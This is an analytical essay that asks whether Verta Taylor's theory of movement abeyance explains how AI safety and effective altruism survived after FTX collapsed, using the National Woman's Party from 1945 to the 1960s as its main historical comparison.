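# Movement abeyance and the survival of AI safety work after the FTX collapse

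## Abeyance, effective altruism and the FTX collapse

In the sociology of social movements, abeyance is a period in which a movement survives, much reduced, in a hostile environment until it can mobilize widely again. The American sociologist Verta Taylor set out the idea in a 1989 article about the National Woman's Party, a small organization that, on her account, sustained American feminism until its revival in the 1960s. The idea may also apply to AI safety, the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and its foundation, which had quickly become one of the field's largest funders, collapsed too. Did a small core of organizations, funders and networks sustain AI safety work in the years that followed, as the National Woman's Party sustained feminism?

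### Effective altruism, AI safety and FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. Two years later, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford. Its members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. The Oxford group chose the name "effective altruism" in 2011 for its umbrella organization. Around the same time, its careers service, 80,000 Hours, began advising graduates, some of whom took up "earning to give", which means choosing a well-paid job to donate most of the salary.

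The worry about AI came from a different circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been writing about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented the worry in academic form. It fit how effective altruists compare causes, by asking how large a problem is, how few people work on it, and how much an extra person or dollar would help. If advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans, the loss would include all the generations who would otherwise have lived, and hardly anyone was working on the problem. So even a small chance of reducing the risk seemed well worth pursuing to people who accepted these premises. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz fund, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. By 2022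 EA donors supplied most of the philanthropic money in the field, although many AI safety researchers never thought of themselves as effective altruists.

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous example of earning to give. MacAskill had discussed the idea with him about a decade before FTX collapsed, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT. Bankman-Fried later founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then FTX. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, with AI among its main funding areas. In early November 2022 a press report about Alameda's finances set off a rush of withdrawals from FTX, which could not pay its customers because it had passed their deposits to Alameda. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

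When FTX collapsed, organizations lost grants they had budgeted for, and some that had already received money had to consider whether the bankruptcy estate would demand it back. Effective altruism, which had held up Bankman-Fried as an example, had to explain his fraud. Abeyance theory, which describes how movements survive in hostile environments, seems to fit this situation, but it is fairly specific, and whether it applies depends on its details.

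### Where the idea comes from

In *Abeyance structure*, a dictionary entry in French, Florence Johsua (2009) traces the term "abeyance" to a 1983 book by the sociologist Ephraim Mizruchi, who was interested in social control. Mizruchi argued that a society needs somewhere to put its surplus people. The surplus grows when more children survive, and when organizations cut positions and push people who had a settled place to the margins, where they are more likely to join a protest. Wars, crusades and expanding trade absorb some of these people. In medieval Europe, monasteries and the Beguinages, communities of lay religious women, also absorbed some. Mizruchi observed that monasteries kept people out of trouble, and that church and town authorities knew this, although nobody became a monk for that reason.

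Taylor kept the mechanism but argued that a place that holds dissidents can preserve their dissent as well as the social order. Taylor was writing against colleagues who treated the protest movements of the 1960s as if they had no predecessors. The women's movement of that decade had many links to the suffrage campaign that ended in 1920, and most studies had ignored them.

In Johsua's account, a mass movement builds a base and wins some influence before the political and social climate turns against it. Supporters then leave, and the most active members become isolated. Some of them can use their skills in routine work elsewhere. If there isn't enough such work, other structures may appear and give the activists a refuge. The refuge prevents them from desperately escalating their conflict with the authorities or scattering, either of which could end the movement. The people and their ideas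 are therefore still there when conditions improve.

Taylor and Crossley (2022) give a more recent definition in *Abeyance*, describing a movement that sustains itself and still challenges authorities in a hostile political and cultural environment. They add that the surviving pockets of activity can start a new cycle of "the same or a new movement". This makes the theory more widely applicable but harder to refute, since almost any later movement includes a few veterans of an earlier one.

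Taylor's account of abeyance begins with a mass movement, and neither EA nor AI safety was one in 2022. EA had recruited largely from selective universities, and AI safety was a small professional field with almost no public following. A movement that has always been a small core can't shrink to one as the suffrage movement did. The comparison can still be useful, but it has to rest on what changed after November 2022, because the field's small size alone isn't evidence of abeyance.

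### What an abeyance structure does, and what it is like

An abeyance structure is the organization or network that holds a movement together during abeyance. Taylor's 1989 article, quoted in White and Finnegan's *Organizing in abeyance* (2016), gave it three functions. It keeps activist networks alive. It sustains a repertoire, meaning the goals members pursue and the tactics they know how to use. It also promotes a collective identity, a shared sense of who the members are and what they are for, which gives them "a sense of mission and moral purpose". Later researchers have applied the same division to very different movements. *Together all the way?*, a study of Islamist networks in the Lebanese city of Tripoli over three decades, looks for continuity in people and networks, in goals and repertoires, and in identities and symbols.

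Johsua's example is the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire (LCR), a French far-left party that dates from 1966, grew sharply during the upheaval of May 1968 and lost most of its members and sympathizers in the 1980s. It illustrates all three functions: its remaining activists kept their places in unions and associations (networks), still knew how to organize various kinds of protest (repertoire), and continued to think of themselves as communists and Trotskyists (identity). The party revived with the strikes of late 1995 and more strongly after the 2002 presidential election.

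Taylor also listed five characteristics that help such a structure last, and the LCR can illustrate each.

- Temporality is the length of time that members stay. A small group that remains for years holds an organization together better than a larger one with high turnover. The LCR of the 1980s came down to a few loyal members with a history of shared struggles.
- Purposive commitment is attachment to the cause itself, strong enough to outlast poor rewards and poor odds. LCR members held to the revolutionary project when they could have put their energy into something with better prospects.
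- Exclusiveness is the narrowing of membership to a small and similar group of dedicated activists. The LCR lost its broad base and kept its militants.
- Centralization is the concentration of decisions and resources, which brings stability, coordination and technical skill. The LCR had a disciplined chain of command, and it also had premises and a printing press, so it could keep up a minimum of activity in the worst years.
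- Culture is a set of ideas and practices that makes sense of staying in a marginal group. The LCR offered its members an account of the world in which capitalism was the problem and socialism the answer.

These are claims about cause and effect, and a single party that had all five features and survived is weak evidence for them. Another party with the same features could have died out, and nobody would then have written about it as an example of abeyance.

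Two of the characteristics, exclusiveness and centralization, are also poor evidence of abeyance in the case of AI safety. EA was already selective before FTX fell, and a handful of donors already decided where most of the money went. A researcher who finds these traits in 2024 may therefore be seeing what was already there in 2021. They would count as evidence if the movement became more selective or more centralized under pressure and survived partly for that reason.

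Johsua points out that Taylor's definition is ambiguous. The abeyance structure could be the movement's own organization, operating at a reduced level, or another body that shelters the activists in the meantime. During the bad years many LCR members put their effort into the SUD trade unions, the housing-rights group DAL and the unemployed people's group AC!, which seemed to them more useful than the party. Johsua thinks the party survived because its members could be active elsewhere while the organization stayed in place. For AI safety, the first reading points to EA's own organizations and funders. The second would also include universities, think tanks, government institutes and perhaps the AI companies, all of which employ people who came through EA. A "core" is much easier to find on the second reading, so finding one is less significant.

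### Outcomes that look like abeyance

It can be hard to tell whether a shrunken movement is in abeyance or dying. White and Finnegan faced this difficulty when they studied the American campaign for single-payer healthcare, which would replace private insurers with the federal government. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended coverage but kept private insurance at the center, and many of the campaign's supporters decided the problem was solved. Of the 36 leaders White and Finnegan interviewed in 2013 and 2014, 25 said the movement had lost energy because of the new law. A nurse who organized for the campaign recalled that crowded meetings had dwindled after the law passed.

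White and Finnegan concede that there is "no clear method" for telling abeyance from the end of a movement while events are under way. They judged the single-payer movement to be in abeyance because its leaders still saw openings and were making plans, and its organizations still existed. Later events support that judgment, since Bernie Sanders introduced a single-payer bill in the Senate in 2017 with sixteen co-sponsors. But leaders of a dying movement would also report hopes and plans, and the way White and Finnegan chose interviewees favored a finding of survival. They began with two leaders they knew and followed recommendations from there, so they heard mainly from people who had stayed, about half of whom made their living from the cause.

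A better test is to track the people who left. Simiti's review of research on activists' paths cites four identified by the sociologist Catherine Corrigall-Brown: some activists persist, some transfer to other organizations, some drop out and come back later, and some leave protest for good. When a movement dies, most exits are permanent, and the organizations close or lose the skills they once had. White and Finnegan infer from earlier studies that a movement is most likely to die when an opponent offers activists something attractive or when leaders can't maintain a common identity. But the test is limited because a person who has left for good looks exactly like one who will return in five years.

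Absorption into institutions is harder to recognize because it can look like success. *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, from a research project at the Australian National University, describes how movements that achieve some of their goals turn into something else, as when feminist activists found careers in government or ran refuges for victims of domestic violence. Some call this a long march through the institutions and others call it co-option. Headcounts can't show whether a movement has been absorbed, because the same people are still at work and may be better paid. More useful evidence is what they do when the institution's interests conflict with the movement's goals, and whether anyone outside can still apply pressure. The project notes that feminist gains within the Australian state proved precarious once visible activity outside it had faded. In AI safety, the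 obvious candidates for absorption are researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems. A safety team that can delay a product is still pursuing the movement's aims, while one that only makes the product more reliable may not be.

A cause can also outgrow the movement it came from. The movement may shrink, split or fall into disgrace while the cause recruits from elsewhere, and it would then be wrong to call the cause dormant. LCR members, for example, helped build the movement against corporate globalization in the 1990s, but that movement was never simply the LCR in another form. For AI safety, this is perhaps the most serious rival to the abeyance explanation. It predicts that AI safety grew while EA contracted, that newcomers increasingly arrived without passing through EA groups, and that new money came from donors with no EA history. Abeyance predicts that AI safety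 itself contracted and then recovered through the old networks. Surveys of how people entered the field can help separate the two explanations, as can lists of who funds and founds its organizations.

The decline may have been an ordinary dip. Intense activism rarely lasts, and the ANU project cites the political scientist Sidney Tarrow for the view that movements are naturally short-lived, because the emotions that drive them are volatile and conditions change. Participation could therefore fall after a few years of fast growth even without a hostile environment. If that is all that happened, similar movements without a scandal should show a similar decline at a similar point, and activity should recover without much help from a committed core. Whether a movement seems to have declined also depends on what is measured. In 1976, members of the Women's Electoral Lobby in Australia complained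 that the press thought their movement was over merely because they had stopped marching with placards, when their influence on policy was just beginning.

These outcomes can overlap. A movement might permanently lose its student groups, see companies absorb half its researchers, and keep a small core that fits Taylor's description. It is therefore safer to ask about particular parts of EA and AI safety than about the whole.

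### Two hostile periods

Much of the confusion about AI safety after FTX comes from running together two stretches of hostility that had different targets and different causes.

From November 2022, EA's problem was its reputation. The FTX fraud damaged it first. A year later, OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, which damaged it further because some of the directors had ties to EA and much of the press coverage blamed the movement. This hostility toward the EA community and its name did not extend in the same way to the idea that advanced AI might be dangerous. ChatGPT appeared 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and in 2023 AI safety had its most receptive audience yet. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the British government held an international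 summit on AI safety that November.

The later hostility was political and aimed at AI safety as a policy agenda. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, and the following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The FTX collapse caused none of this, though opponents of regulation did use EA's bad reputation against safety advocates. A policy group that lost its access in Washington in 2025 lost it because of an election and an industry with a great deal of money at stake.

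This distinction matters for the abeyance claim because the closure of an EA student group in 2023 and the struggles of an AI policy group in 2025 can't both be attributed to the same hostile environment. The claim may fit EA in the first period and AI safety policy in the second, and technical research on AI safety may never have been in abeyance.

### Five questions for every case

The ANU project set out to develop criteria for judging whether a movement is flourishing, in abeyance or over, which suggests that the field had no agreed criteria. The five questions below follow the order of Taylor's process and apply equally to the National Woman's Party, to movements that never recovered and to the different parts of EA and AI safety.

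1. Was the environment hostile? The hostility has to come from outside, and it has to hit the part of the movement under discussion. The loss of a single large donor is a shock, but other donors may be perfectly willing to step in.
2. Did participation fall? Members, staff, money and public activity can move in different directions, so each needs its own figures, with a date before the trouble to compare them with. If nothing fell, there was no abeyance, however unpleasant the period felt.
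3. Did a core survive? It should be possible to name the organizations, funders or networks and to show that largely the same people kept them going. A core that someone can identify only after the revival is suspect.
4. Did it perform the three functions? An office with a bank account may do nothing for activist networks, for goals and tactics or for collective identity. A core can also do one of these well and fail at the others, for instance by funding research while the people who do it stop feeling that they belong to anything.
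5. Did the later wave draw on it? This is the hardest of the five. The link should be something concrete, such as founders who came out of the core, plans it had drafted or money it had kept available, and there should be some reason to think that the new wave would have been smaller, later or different without it. AI systems were becoming more capable throughout these years, and that alone might have brought the public to the subject.

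## The National Woman's Party, 1945 to the 1960s

The National Woman's Party began as the militant wing of the American suffrage campaign. Alice Paul and Lucy Burns started it in 1913 within the main suffrage association but soon broke away, because they wanted a constitutional amendment instead of a slow state-by-state campaign. Members picketed the White House and went on hunger strike when they were imprisoned for it. Women won the vote in 1920. According to the Alice Paul Institute's *National Woman's Party*, Paul wrote the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) in 1923 to guarantee women full legal equality with men, and campaigned for it for the rest of her life.

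Taylor built the theory of abeyance on the party's least successful years, so if the theory doesn't hold for this party, it is unlikely to hold anywhere. She had studied those years with the historian Leila Rupp. Their book *Survival in the Doldrums* (1987) used interviews, letters and memoirs to document a women's rights movement in a period when most people thought there hadn't been one.

### The postwar climate

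After the war, the government and the press wanted women back at home. Federal propaganda had recruited women into the munitions plants, and *On Account of Sex* (Harrison, 1989) describes how it changed direction before the fighting ended. In polls, 60 to 85 percent of women in war work wanted to keep those jobs. Companies laid women off at a rate 75 percent higher than men's, and the federal government stopped paying for daycare. Most of the women soon found other work, typically clerical or service jobs at lower pay.

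Feminism became disreputable. In the 1947 bestseller *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex*, Ferdinand Lundberg and Marynia Farnham called it a "deep illness" and interpreted women's wish for education, jobs and political power as an attempt at symbolic castration. Women's magazines repeated the attack. Women who led national organizations learned to avoid the word "feminism." Margaret Hickey, president of the National Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs (BPW), announced in 1945 that the days of "the old, selfish, strident feminism" were over, although her federation supported the ERA and equal pay. Taylor reports that only the National Woman's Party still called itself feminist. Harrison thinks even its members used the word mostly among themselves.

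Taylor also points to politics. According to the summary of her article in Kaftan's *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance* (2020), women's rights advocates lacked access to the political system and support from it. This is only partly true, since the party's lobbyists could get into congressional offices whenever they liked and both major parties had endorsed the ERA by 1944, but they couldn't get a usable result. In July 1946 the Senate voted for the amendment by 38 to 35, well short of the two-thirds it needed. The Senate passed it by large margins in 1950 and 1953, but only after Senator Carl Hayden had added a rider that defeated its purpose by protecting all of women's special "rights, benefits, or exemptions". In the House, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee held no hearings on the amendment between 1949 and 1971, according to Freeman's *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII* (1991).

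Much of the organized opposition to the ERA came from other advocates for women. The Women's Bureau in the Department of Labor led a coalition of unions and women's groups that had spent decades winning laws to limit working hours, night shifts and heavy lifting for women. Both sides agreed that the ERA, as the party understood it, would abolish those laws. The coalition's committee to defeat the amendment eventually included 43 national organizations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union. So the party faced both a culture hostile to feminism and a feud with people who also wanted to improve women's lives. Only the hostile culture is a hostile environment in Taylor's sense.

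### How far membership fell

Taylor's figures come from the party's own records, and they show a steep decline.

| | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members, late suffrage campaign to 1945 | 60,000 | 4,000 | 93% |
| All members, 1945 to 1952 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 65% |
| "Active" members, 1947 to 1952 | 627 | 200 | 68% |

The party lost almost 98 percent of its members between the suffrage years and 1952, though the early numbers are shaky. Inez Haynes Irwin's 1921 history, *The Story of the Womans Party*, puts membership at 50,000. Harrison calls the 1945 figure of 4,000 highly inflated, since only about 600 people paid annual dues. The 1947 count of 627 "active" members is close to that number and is probably the better guide to the party's real size.

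The timing of the losses matters more for the theory. The party claimed ten thousand members in the 1920s. If that is roughly right, some 50,000 of the 58,600 members it lost by 1952 had left long before *Modern Woman* appeared. Most of them had presumably joined to win the vote and left once they had it. The postwar climate then made it hard to recruit new members.

Women's organizations in general did not shrink either. BPW had 65,000 members when it made the ERA a legislative priority in 1937, and 150,000 by 1964. If BPW counts as part of the women's movement, it is hard to say that the movement was in abeyance in the 1950s. Taylor could reply that endorsing an amendment is not the same as working for it, and Freeman observes that the ERA's other supporters did little more than pass resolutions. The party was the only group whose whole purpose was women's legal equality.

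### What held the party together

Almost everyone in the postwar party had taken part in the suffrage fight, so by 1950 a typical member had been in the cause for thirty years or more. Paul lived at the headquarters until 1972, according to *Alice Paul*, a National Park Service brochure. Taylor calls this long service temporality. Because of it, the party never had to teach its members how to lobby, but they also grew old together. The party eventually could no longer publish its journal, *Equal Rights*. Neumann (1994) concludes in *National Woman's Party and the Equal Rights Amendment, 1945-1977* that the party survived without ever thriving because it couldn't attract replacements for members who left.

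Members were almost totally committed to the amendment. Every year they took pledge cards around Congress, and they regularly collected endorsements from more than two-thirds of both houses for a measure that almost everyone else considered dead. Taylor writes that this commitment brought them "a degree of alienation, marginality, and isolation".

The party was exclusive by choice. One member explained that no mass appeal would ever bring in the right type of woman, because "we are an 'elect body' with a single point of agreement". Paul wanted what Harrison calls an "elite vanguard", based in Washington and willing to follow her directions. When the party needed numbers, it created and controlled an umbrella committee of all the organizations that endorsed the ERA, which had five to six million members between them. The other organizations sometimes resented the party's control, but the party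 also did most of the administrative work and paid most of the bills.

The party could pay them because its money came from legacies and wealthy benefactors. This funding was a large part of its centralization, and probably explains more about the party's survival than Taylor's list suggests. An organization that depended on dues would have closed when its paying members fell to 600. Paul's party could stay open after losing nearly all its members, and its leaders could refuse to recruit without bankrupting it.

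The most valuable gift was a house on Capitol Hill, which Alva Belmont, a rich socialite and the party's president, bought for the party in 1929. Belmont House became the center of what Taylor calls the party's culture. Jones's *A Citadel of Women's Independence*, a history of the house for the National Park Service, describes it as a refuge from a male and often hostile Congress. Several members lived there, and others rented rooms when they visited Washington. There were garden parties, a tearoom and a feminist library in the old carriage house. Jones quotes Rupp's finding that in 1945 one member wondered whether a married woman would be accepted. Sharing a house was an old habit by then. Hazel Hunkins-Hallinan, who had lived at the party's 1916 headquarters, remembered that everyone there answered the doorbell, stuffed envelopes and made her own bed.

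Friendship and politics were hard to separate at Belmont House, and Paul urged visitors to write to Congress about the ERA. But the house was also a burden. Congress held its first hearing on demolishing it 24 days after the dedication ceremony in 1931, and senators looking for office space returned to the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. Jones judges that repairs and upkeep took much of the party's energy and most of its resources. People who maintain an abeyance structure may spend a good deal of their time keeping it in existence.

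### The revolts of 1947 and 1953

Some members did not want the party to be a select group. Some state branches wanted to recruit, but the national leadership wouldn't let them. A letter circulated in 1947 accused Paul of treating herself and her circle as an elite "with superabundant intellect and talents" and everyone else as "the commonfolk". Critics also objected to the attention the party gave to the World Woman's Party, an international body Paul had founded, at the expense of organizing at home.

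Doris Stevens was among the rebels. She knew the party well and had written *Jailed for Freedom*, the classic insider's account of the suffrage prisoners. Her faction tried to take over the headquarters and elect its own officers. *Officers and National Organizers I-S*, a set of Library of Congress profiles, records that a federal district judge upheld the claim of Anita Pollitzer, Paul's successor as leader, and that Stevens left the party in 1947. The party argued over expansion again in 1953, and it lost members both times.

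These fights suggest that outside pressures were not the only cause of the party's marginal position. Active membership fell by two-thirds in the five years after the first revolt, and Taylor acknowledges that the conflict was one of the reasons. In her theory, exclusiveness helps a movement survive. The dissidents thought it was destroying their movement, and they were right about the loss of members.

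### Three links to the 1960s

Taylor sees the party as important for what it passed on. She writes that its members' activism played a crucial part in the creation of the President's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and the addition of "sex" to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She also reports that party members joined the National Organization for Women (NOW), the first of the new feminist organizations.

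The claim about the Commission is doubtful. Harrison and Freeman both trace the Commission to the party's opponents. In 1947 the Women's Bureau coalition had proposed a bill as an alternative to the ERA, and it included a commission on women's legal status. Esther Peterson, a former union lobbyist whom President Kennedy appointed to run the Bureau, revived the idea and argued that it would end "the present troublesome and futile agitation over the ERA". Kennedy set the Commission up by executive order so that the party's lobbyists couldn't interfere in Congress, and only one of its members, the tax lawyer Marguerite Rawalt, supported the amendment. The party may still have helped to bring the Commission about, because nobody would have needed to sideline the amendment if it had no champions. But that is very different from the process in Taylor's theory, in which a core hands its people and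 plans to the next wave.

The evidence on the Civil Rights Act is much better. Title VII of the Act forbids employment discrimination, but the bill that reached the House floor didn't mention sex. The party's settled policy was that Congress should never give rights to another group without giving them to women too. In 1956 it had persuaded the House, by 115 votes to 83, to add sex discrimination to the work of a proposed Civil Rights Commission, though that bill never became law. In December 1963 its council asked for a similar change to the new bill. No other national women's organization would help. The party found its sponsor in Howard Smith of Virginia, a committed opponent of civil rights who had backed the ERA since 1943. Martha Griffiths, a Democrat from Michigan, wanted to propose the change herself but let Smith do it because she thought his name would bring in at least a hundred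 Southern votes. He proposed it in a joking speech on February 8, 1964, and the House approved it by 168 to 133.

Freeman uses the House's other votes to challenge the familiar account that "sex" was added to Title VII by accident. The National Archives page on the Act gives a version of that account, describing Smith's motion as a "killer" amendment that was meant to defeat the whole bill and failed to do so. The suspicion is reasonable, since all the men who spoke for the change then voted against the Act. But when John Dowdy, a Texan opponent of the bill, tried to add "sex" to several other parts of it, he lost, by 43 to 115 and 26 to 112 in the two votes that were counted. The House also refused to add "age" to Title VII on the same day that Smith succeeded. If members had been voting for anything that might wreck the bill, these amendments should have passed as well. The Act's supporters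 could also have taken "sex" out two days later, before they passed the Act by 290 to 130, but they left it in.

Freeman concludes that the deciding votes came from Republicans who supported both civil rights and the ERA. If so, forty years of collecting pledge cards had apparently won the party a majority in Congress, though never more than two-thirds. Freeman's conclusion remains an inference because the vote didn't record names, but Griffiths, who helped count, remembered the support as mostly Southern and Republican. A later legal article, *How the Most Important U.S. Civil Rights Law Came to Include Women*, also credits the party and its ERA campaign. The vote is the clearest example in this case of how old skills and contacts can matter once an opportunity appears.

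The agency that enforced Title VII regarded the law's ban on sex discrimination as a "fluke" and tried to ignore it, even though a third of the complaints in the agency's first year alleged such discrimination. *The Women's Movement* recounts that 28 professional women, including the writer Betty Friedan, founded NOW in 1966, and that their first aim was to make the agency enforce the ban. Taylor found that four of the ten signers of NOW's original Statement of Purpose belonged to the National Woman's Party. That is a remarkable share for a group that had been down to 200 active members. It is weaker evidence that the party led them to NOW, because the circles of women's organizations overlapped, and a signer might have come through BPW or one of the government commissions and signed anyway.

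NOW endorsed the ERA in 1967 and Congress passed it in 1972, though too few states ratified it. The party had kept the amendment alive but gained little from the revival, and the new wave built its own organizations. In the 1970s ERA lobbyists met at Belmont House, scholars stayed there, and Paul, who had caused many quarrels, became a symbol of feminist commitment. Neumann dates the party's collapse to Paul's death in 1977, though an organization of that name survived as an educational charity and museum until 2020.

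### What else produced the revival

In Harrison's history, officials and their allies made policy first, and the policy then raised expectations and brought activists into contact with one another. This is the reverse of the order one would expect from Taylor. The Commission began work five years before NOW was founded, and the Equal Pay Act, the first federal law against sex discrimination in private employment, passed three years before the founding. No mass movement was demanding either the Commission or the Act. The Commission's 1963 report listed the disadvantages women faced in work, education and social security, and the government distributed more than 83,000 copies within a year.

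Labor deserves much of the credit for this. Peterson had lobbied for the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, and the program she brought to the Kennedy administration came from the coalition of unions and women's groups around the Women's Bureau. That coalition was arguably an abeyance structure too. It had kept its networks since the suffrage years, and it had a program, a staff and a permanent office inside the government. It lacked a feminist identity and never wanted one. Taylor may have singled out the party because it most resembled the later movement, although the coalition had done as much to prepare the way for that movement.

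The civil rights movement did more than either, because without it there would have been no Civil Rights Act to amend. Freeman thinks it highly improbable that Congress would have passed a separate law against sex discrimination in employment, given that the much milder Equal Pay Act took two years of lobbying and covered only 61 percent of working women. Civil rights activists also showed what to ask for and how to ask for it. When the amended bill reached the Senate, Rawalt turned to Pauli Murray, a Black lawyer who could write from experience about both race and sex discrimination. Murray's memorandum in favor of keeping "sex" in the bill went to the president, the attorney general and key senators, while BPW members flooded the Republican leader's office with telegrams. The National Woman's Party, with a few hundred members, could not have done that alone, but it did persuade Senator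 Margaret Chase Smith to rally her Republican colleagues.

Sociologists debate how one movement sets off another. The usual explanation is that successful protest inspires imitation. Minkoff (1997), in *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, argues that growth in the number of movement organizations is also essential, and uses civil rights and feminism as the test case. Both explanations depend on the influence of another large and expanding movement, which abeyance theory tends to leave out. That influence was especially important for the younger and more radical groups of the late 1960s, many of whose members had learned to organize in civil rights campaigns and had noticed how the men there treated them. Taylor's claim is strongest for the liberal branch that formed around NOW.

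Women's lives were also changing in ways no organization had planned. In 1940, 15 percent of wives worked outside the home, and by 1960, 30.5 percent did. The number of women earning bachelor's degrees rose from about 103,000 in 1950 to 127,000 in 1959. Every year more women could discover that employers paid them less than men and promoted them more slowly.

Feminism's revival had so many causes that it would very likely have happened in some form without the National Woman's Party, but the party influenced the form it took. Without the party, "sex" would probably not have been in Title VII in 1964, NOW's founders would have lacked their first grievance, and the new movement would not have had a constitutional amendment already drafted and familiar to Congress. That is a substantial legacy for so few people, though it falls short of having kept feminism alive.

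### What exclusiveness cost

The party had at least one chance to broaden its support. Florence Kitchelt, a former settlement worker and suffrage organizer in Connecticut, had belonged to the groups that opposed the ERA but changed her mind in 1943. *How Did Florence Kitchelt Bring Together Social Feminists and Equal Rights Feminists* (Moon and Sklar, 2010) follows her attempt to end the feud. Kitchelt argued that "equal" need not mean "identical", so the amendment could coexist with laws protecting women at work. She believed that saying so would take away the opponents' best argument. When she set up a state committee and wanted to leave the party's name off it, Pollitzer wrote to Paul in alarm. Other leaders told Kitchelt that labor laws must apply to the job, not the worker's sex, and one asked her to stop confusing congressmen.

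They had a point. Ella Sherwin, a printer and union member, warned Kitchelt that the amendment had a settled meaning and that quoting authorities who disagreed could change it. Women in skilled trades competed directly with men, and a limit on women's hours could cost them their jobs. The League of Women Voters, on the other side, also rebuffed Kitchelt, so Paul was not solely to blame for the deadlock. Still, the party turned away the person making the most serious effort to end it.

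Kitchelt's campaign ran until 1956, and the party outlasted it by decades, which supports Taylor's view that a narrow group holds together better than a broad one. But BPW, an open and much larger group, more than doubled in size while backing the same amendment. A group therefore didn't have to be exclusive to survive the 1950s, although exclusiveness may have been necessary for one run by Paul.

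The party's failings on class and race were more serious. Its members were largely wealthy and highly educated women, and its program reflected their lives. The party cared most about the right to a professional career, and Harrison notes that it largely ignored the fact that most working women had low-paid jobs and no route into the professions. It also didn't address how a mother without paid help could manage a professional career.

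The party's record on race goes back to the suffrage victory. *How Did the National Woman's Party Address the Issue of the Enfranchisement*, a collection of documents from 1919 to 1924, shows that Paul considered the exclusion of Black women from the polls in the South a race issue and therefore outside the party's concerns. Many of the party's Southern members believed in white supremacy, and Paul wanted to keep them. According to Harrison, after 1945 the party tolerated racists, Paul often expressed racist views, and party lobbyists told Southern politicians that white women shouldn't lack rights that Black men had. During the Title VII campaign, the party distributed a pamphlet arguing that discrimination against women workers was worse than discrimination against "Negro and Non-White Men".

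Black women's organizations had their own reasons to keep their distance from the party. They regarded racism as the main enemy and, like white women's groups, disagreed about the ERA. The National Association of Colored Women endorsed the amendment, but the National Council of Negro Women opposed it in 1944. The council worked instead with the Women's Bureau coalition, which was more welcoming and sometimes addressed racism as an issue in its own right. The party's narrowness therefore cut it off from some of the country's most experienced organizers just as the civil rights movement was growing.

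A better-led party could not have avoided this without giving up its greatest success, which depended on a segregationist sponsor and on Southern votes that a party allied with the civil rights movement could not have attracted. The friendships that made the party useful in February 1964 also made it unacceptable to most of the women who joined the women's movement afterwards.

### The comparison with effective altruism

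A post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, has already noted the resemblance. It quotes Taylor's article on the attacks in the press, the shrinking membership, the quarrel over elitism and the links to NOW, and describes some of the passages as "frankly eery analogies with EA". Its author had been looking for movements that went through "winters" and then revived. The post is an informal draft, published during a week when the Forum encourages people to share unfinished work, and its author says they have no formal background in sociology. It is mostly quotations and doesn't specify which EA organization corresponds to the party or what sort of revival to expect. It also repeats the claim about Kennedy's Commission and leaves out the party's record on race. No scholarly work appears to have compared EA or AI safety with the National Woman's Party.

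The analogy is closest on elitism and dependence on a few rich donors, and weakest on how the trouble started. The party shrank because its members had won the vote, and the public later turned against feminism for reasons largely unrelated to the members' actions. EA's reputation collapsed because one of its best-known members had committed a very large fraud.

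## Later studies of women's movements and a Knoxville citizens' group

Taylor built her theory on one organization, which had a headquarters, rich patrons and a leader who stayed for decades. Later researchers applied it to American feminism in the 1980s, a citizens' group in Tennessee, British feminism and the women's movement in Turkey. They kept the basic idea that a movement can survive at a low level of activity, but each found that part of Taylor's account didn't fit their case.

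### The cost of leaving politics

American feminism had a bad decade in the 1980s. The ERA failed in 1982, Ronald Reagan won two landslides, and journalists began writing about "post-feminism". In *Missed Opportunities* (1999), Traci Sawyers and David Meyer examined how this affected public policy. They asked what a movement loses while it waits for conditions to improve, whereas Taylor had asked whether it survives until then.

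According to the ANU project's summary of the American research, some women's organizations had drawn close to the state, while radical groups concentrated on cultural expression and kept away from mainstream politics. Sawyers and Meyer concluded that the movement lost a good deal on policy through this withdrawal, and thought feminists could have mobilized successfully if they had made different strategic choices.

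Their argument depends on a claim about political opportunity, the sociologists' term for how receptive a political system is to a movement's demands. In a passage that Kaftan quotes, they write that a system "need not be either open or closed but may be partly opened". Opportunities differ between issues and between groups, and they change over time. A government hostile to feminism in general may still be persuadable on a particular law, and activists who judge only by the general climate will miss the chance. Gornick and Meyer, writing about the campaign against rape, add that a movement's success includes its prospects for further mobilization as well as the policies it wins. The two can conflict, as they did for the single-payer campaign when the Affordable Care Act satisfied many of its supporters.

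The argument's weak point is that nobody can know what would have happened if feminists had been bolder in the 1980s. They may have withdrawn because they were going to lose anyway. Sawyers and Meyer raised this problem themselves, asking whether the movement's low visibility was "a cause or an effect of a conservative political climate".

There is some evidence that the hostile climate came first. Faupel (2010), in *The Transformation of the U.S. Feminist Movement, 1910-2005*, analyzed 4,900 articles from six feminist periodicals. As conditions turned hostile in the 1920s, and again in the 1980s, the writers generally moved from political goals toward cultural ones and from collective language toward individual language. Some theorists had attributed such changes to conditions peculiar to the late twentieth century, but Faupel found them in the 1920s too. However, the articles date only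 from 1910 to 1930, 1970 to 1985 and 1995 to 2005, so they miss the years Taylor studied. In those years the National Woman's Party kept lobbying despite the climate, and Congress was unreceptive on the ERA but receptive on Title VII. That supports Sawyers and Meyer's view that a hostile climate makes withdrawal more likely but a movement can still refuse to withdraw.

### Two declines in Knoxville

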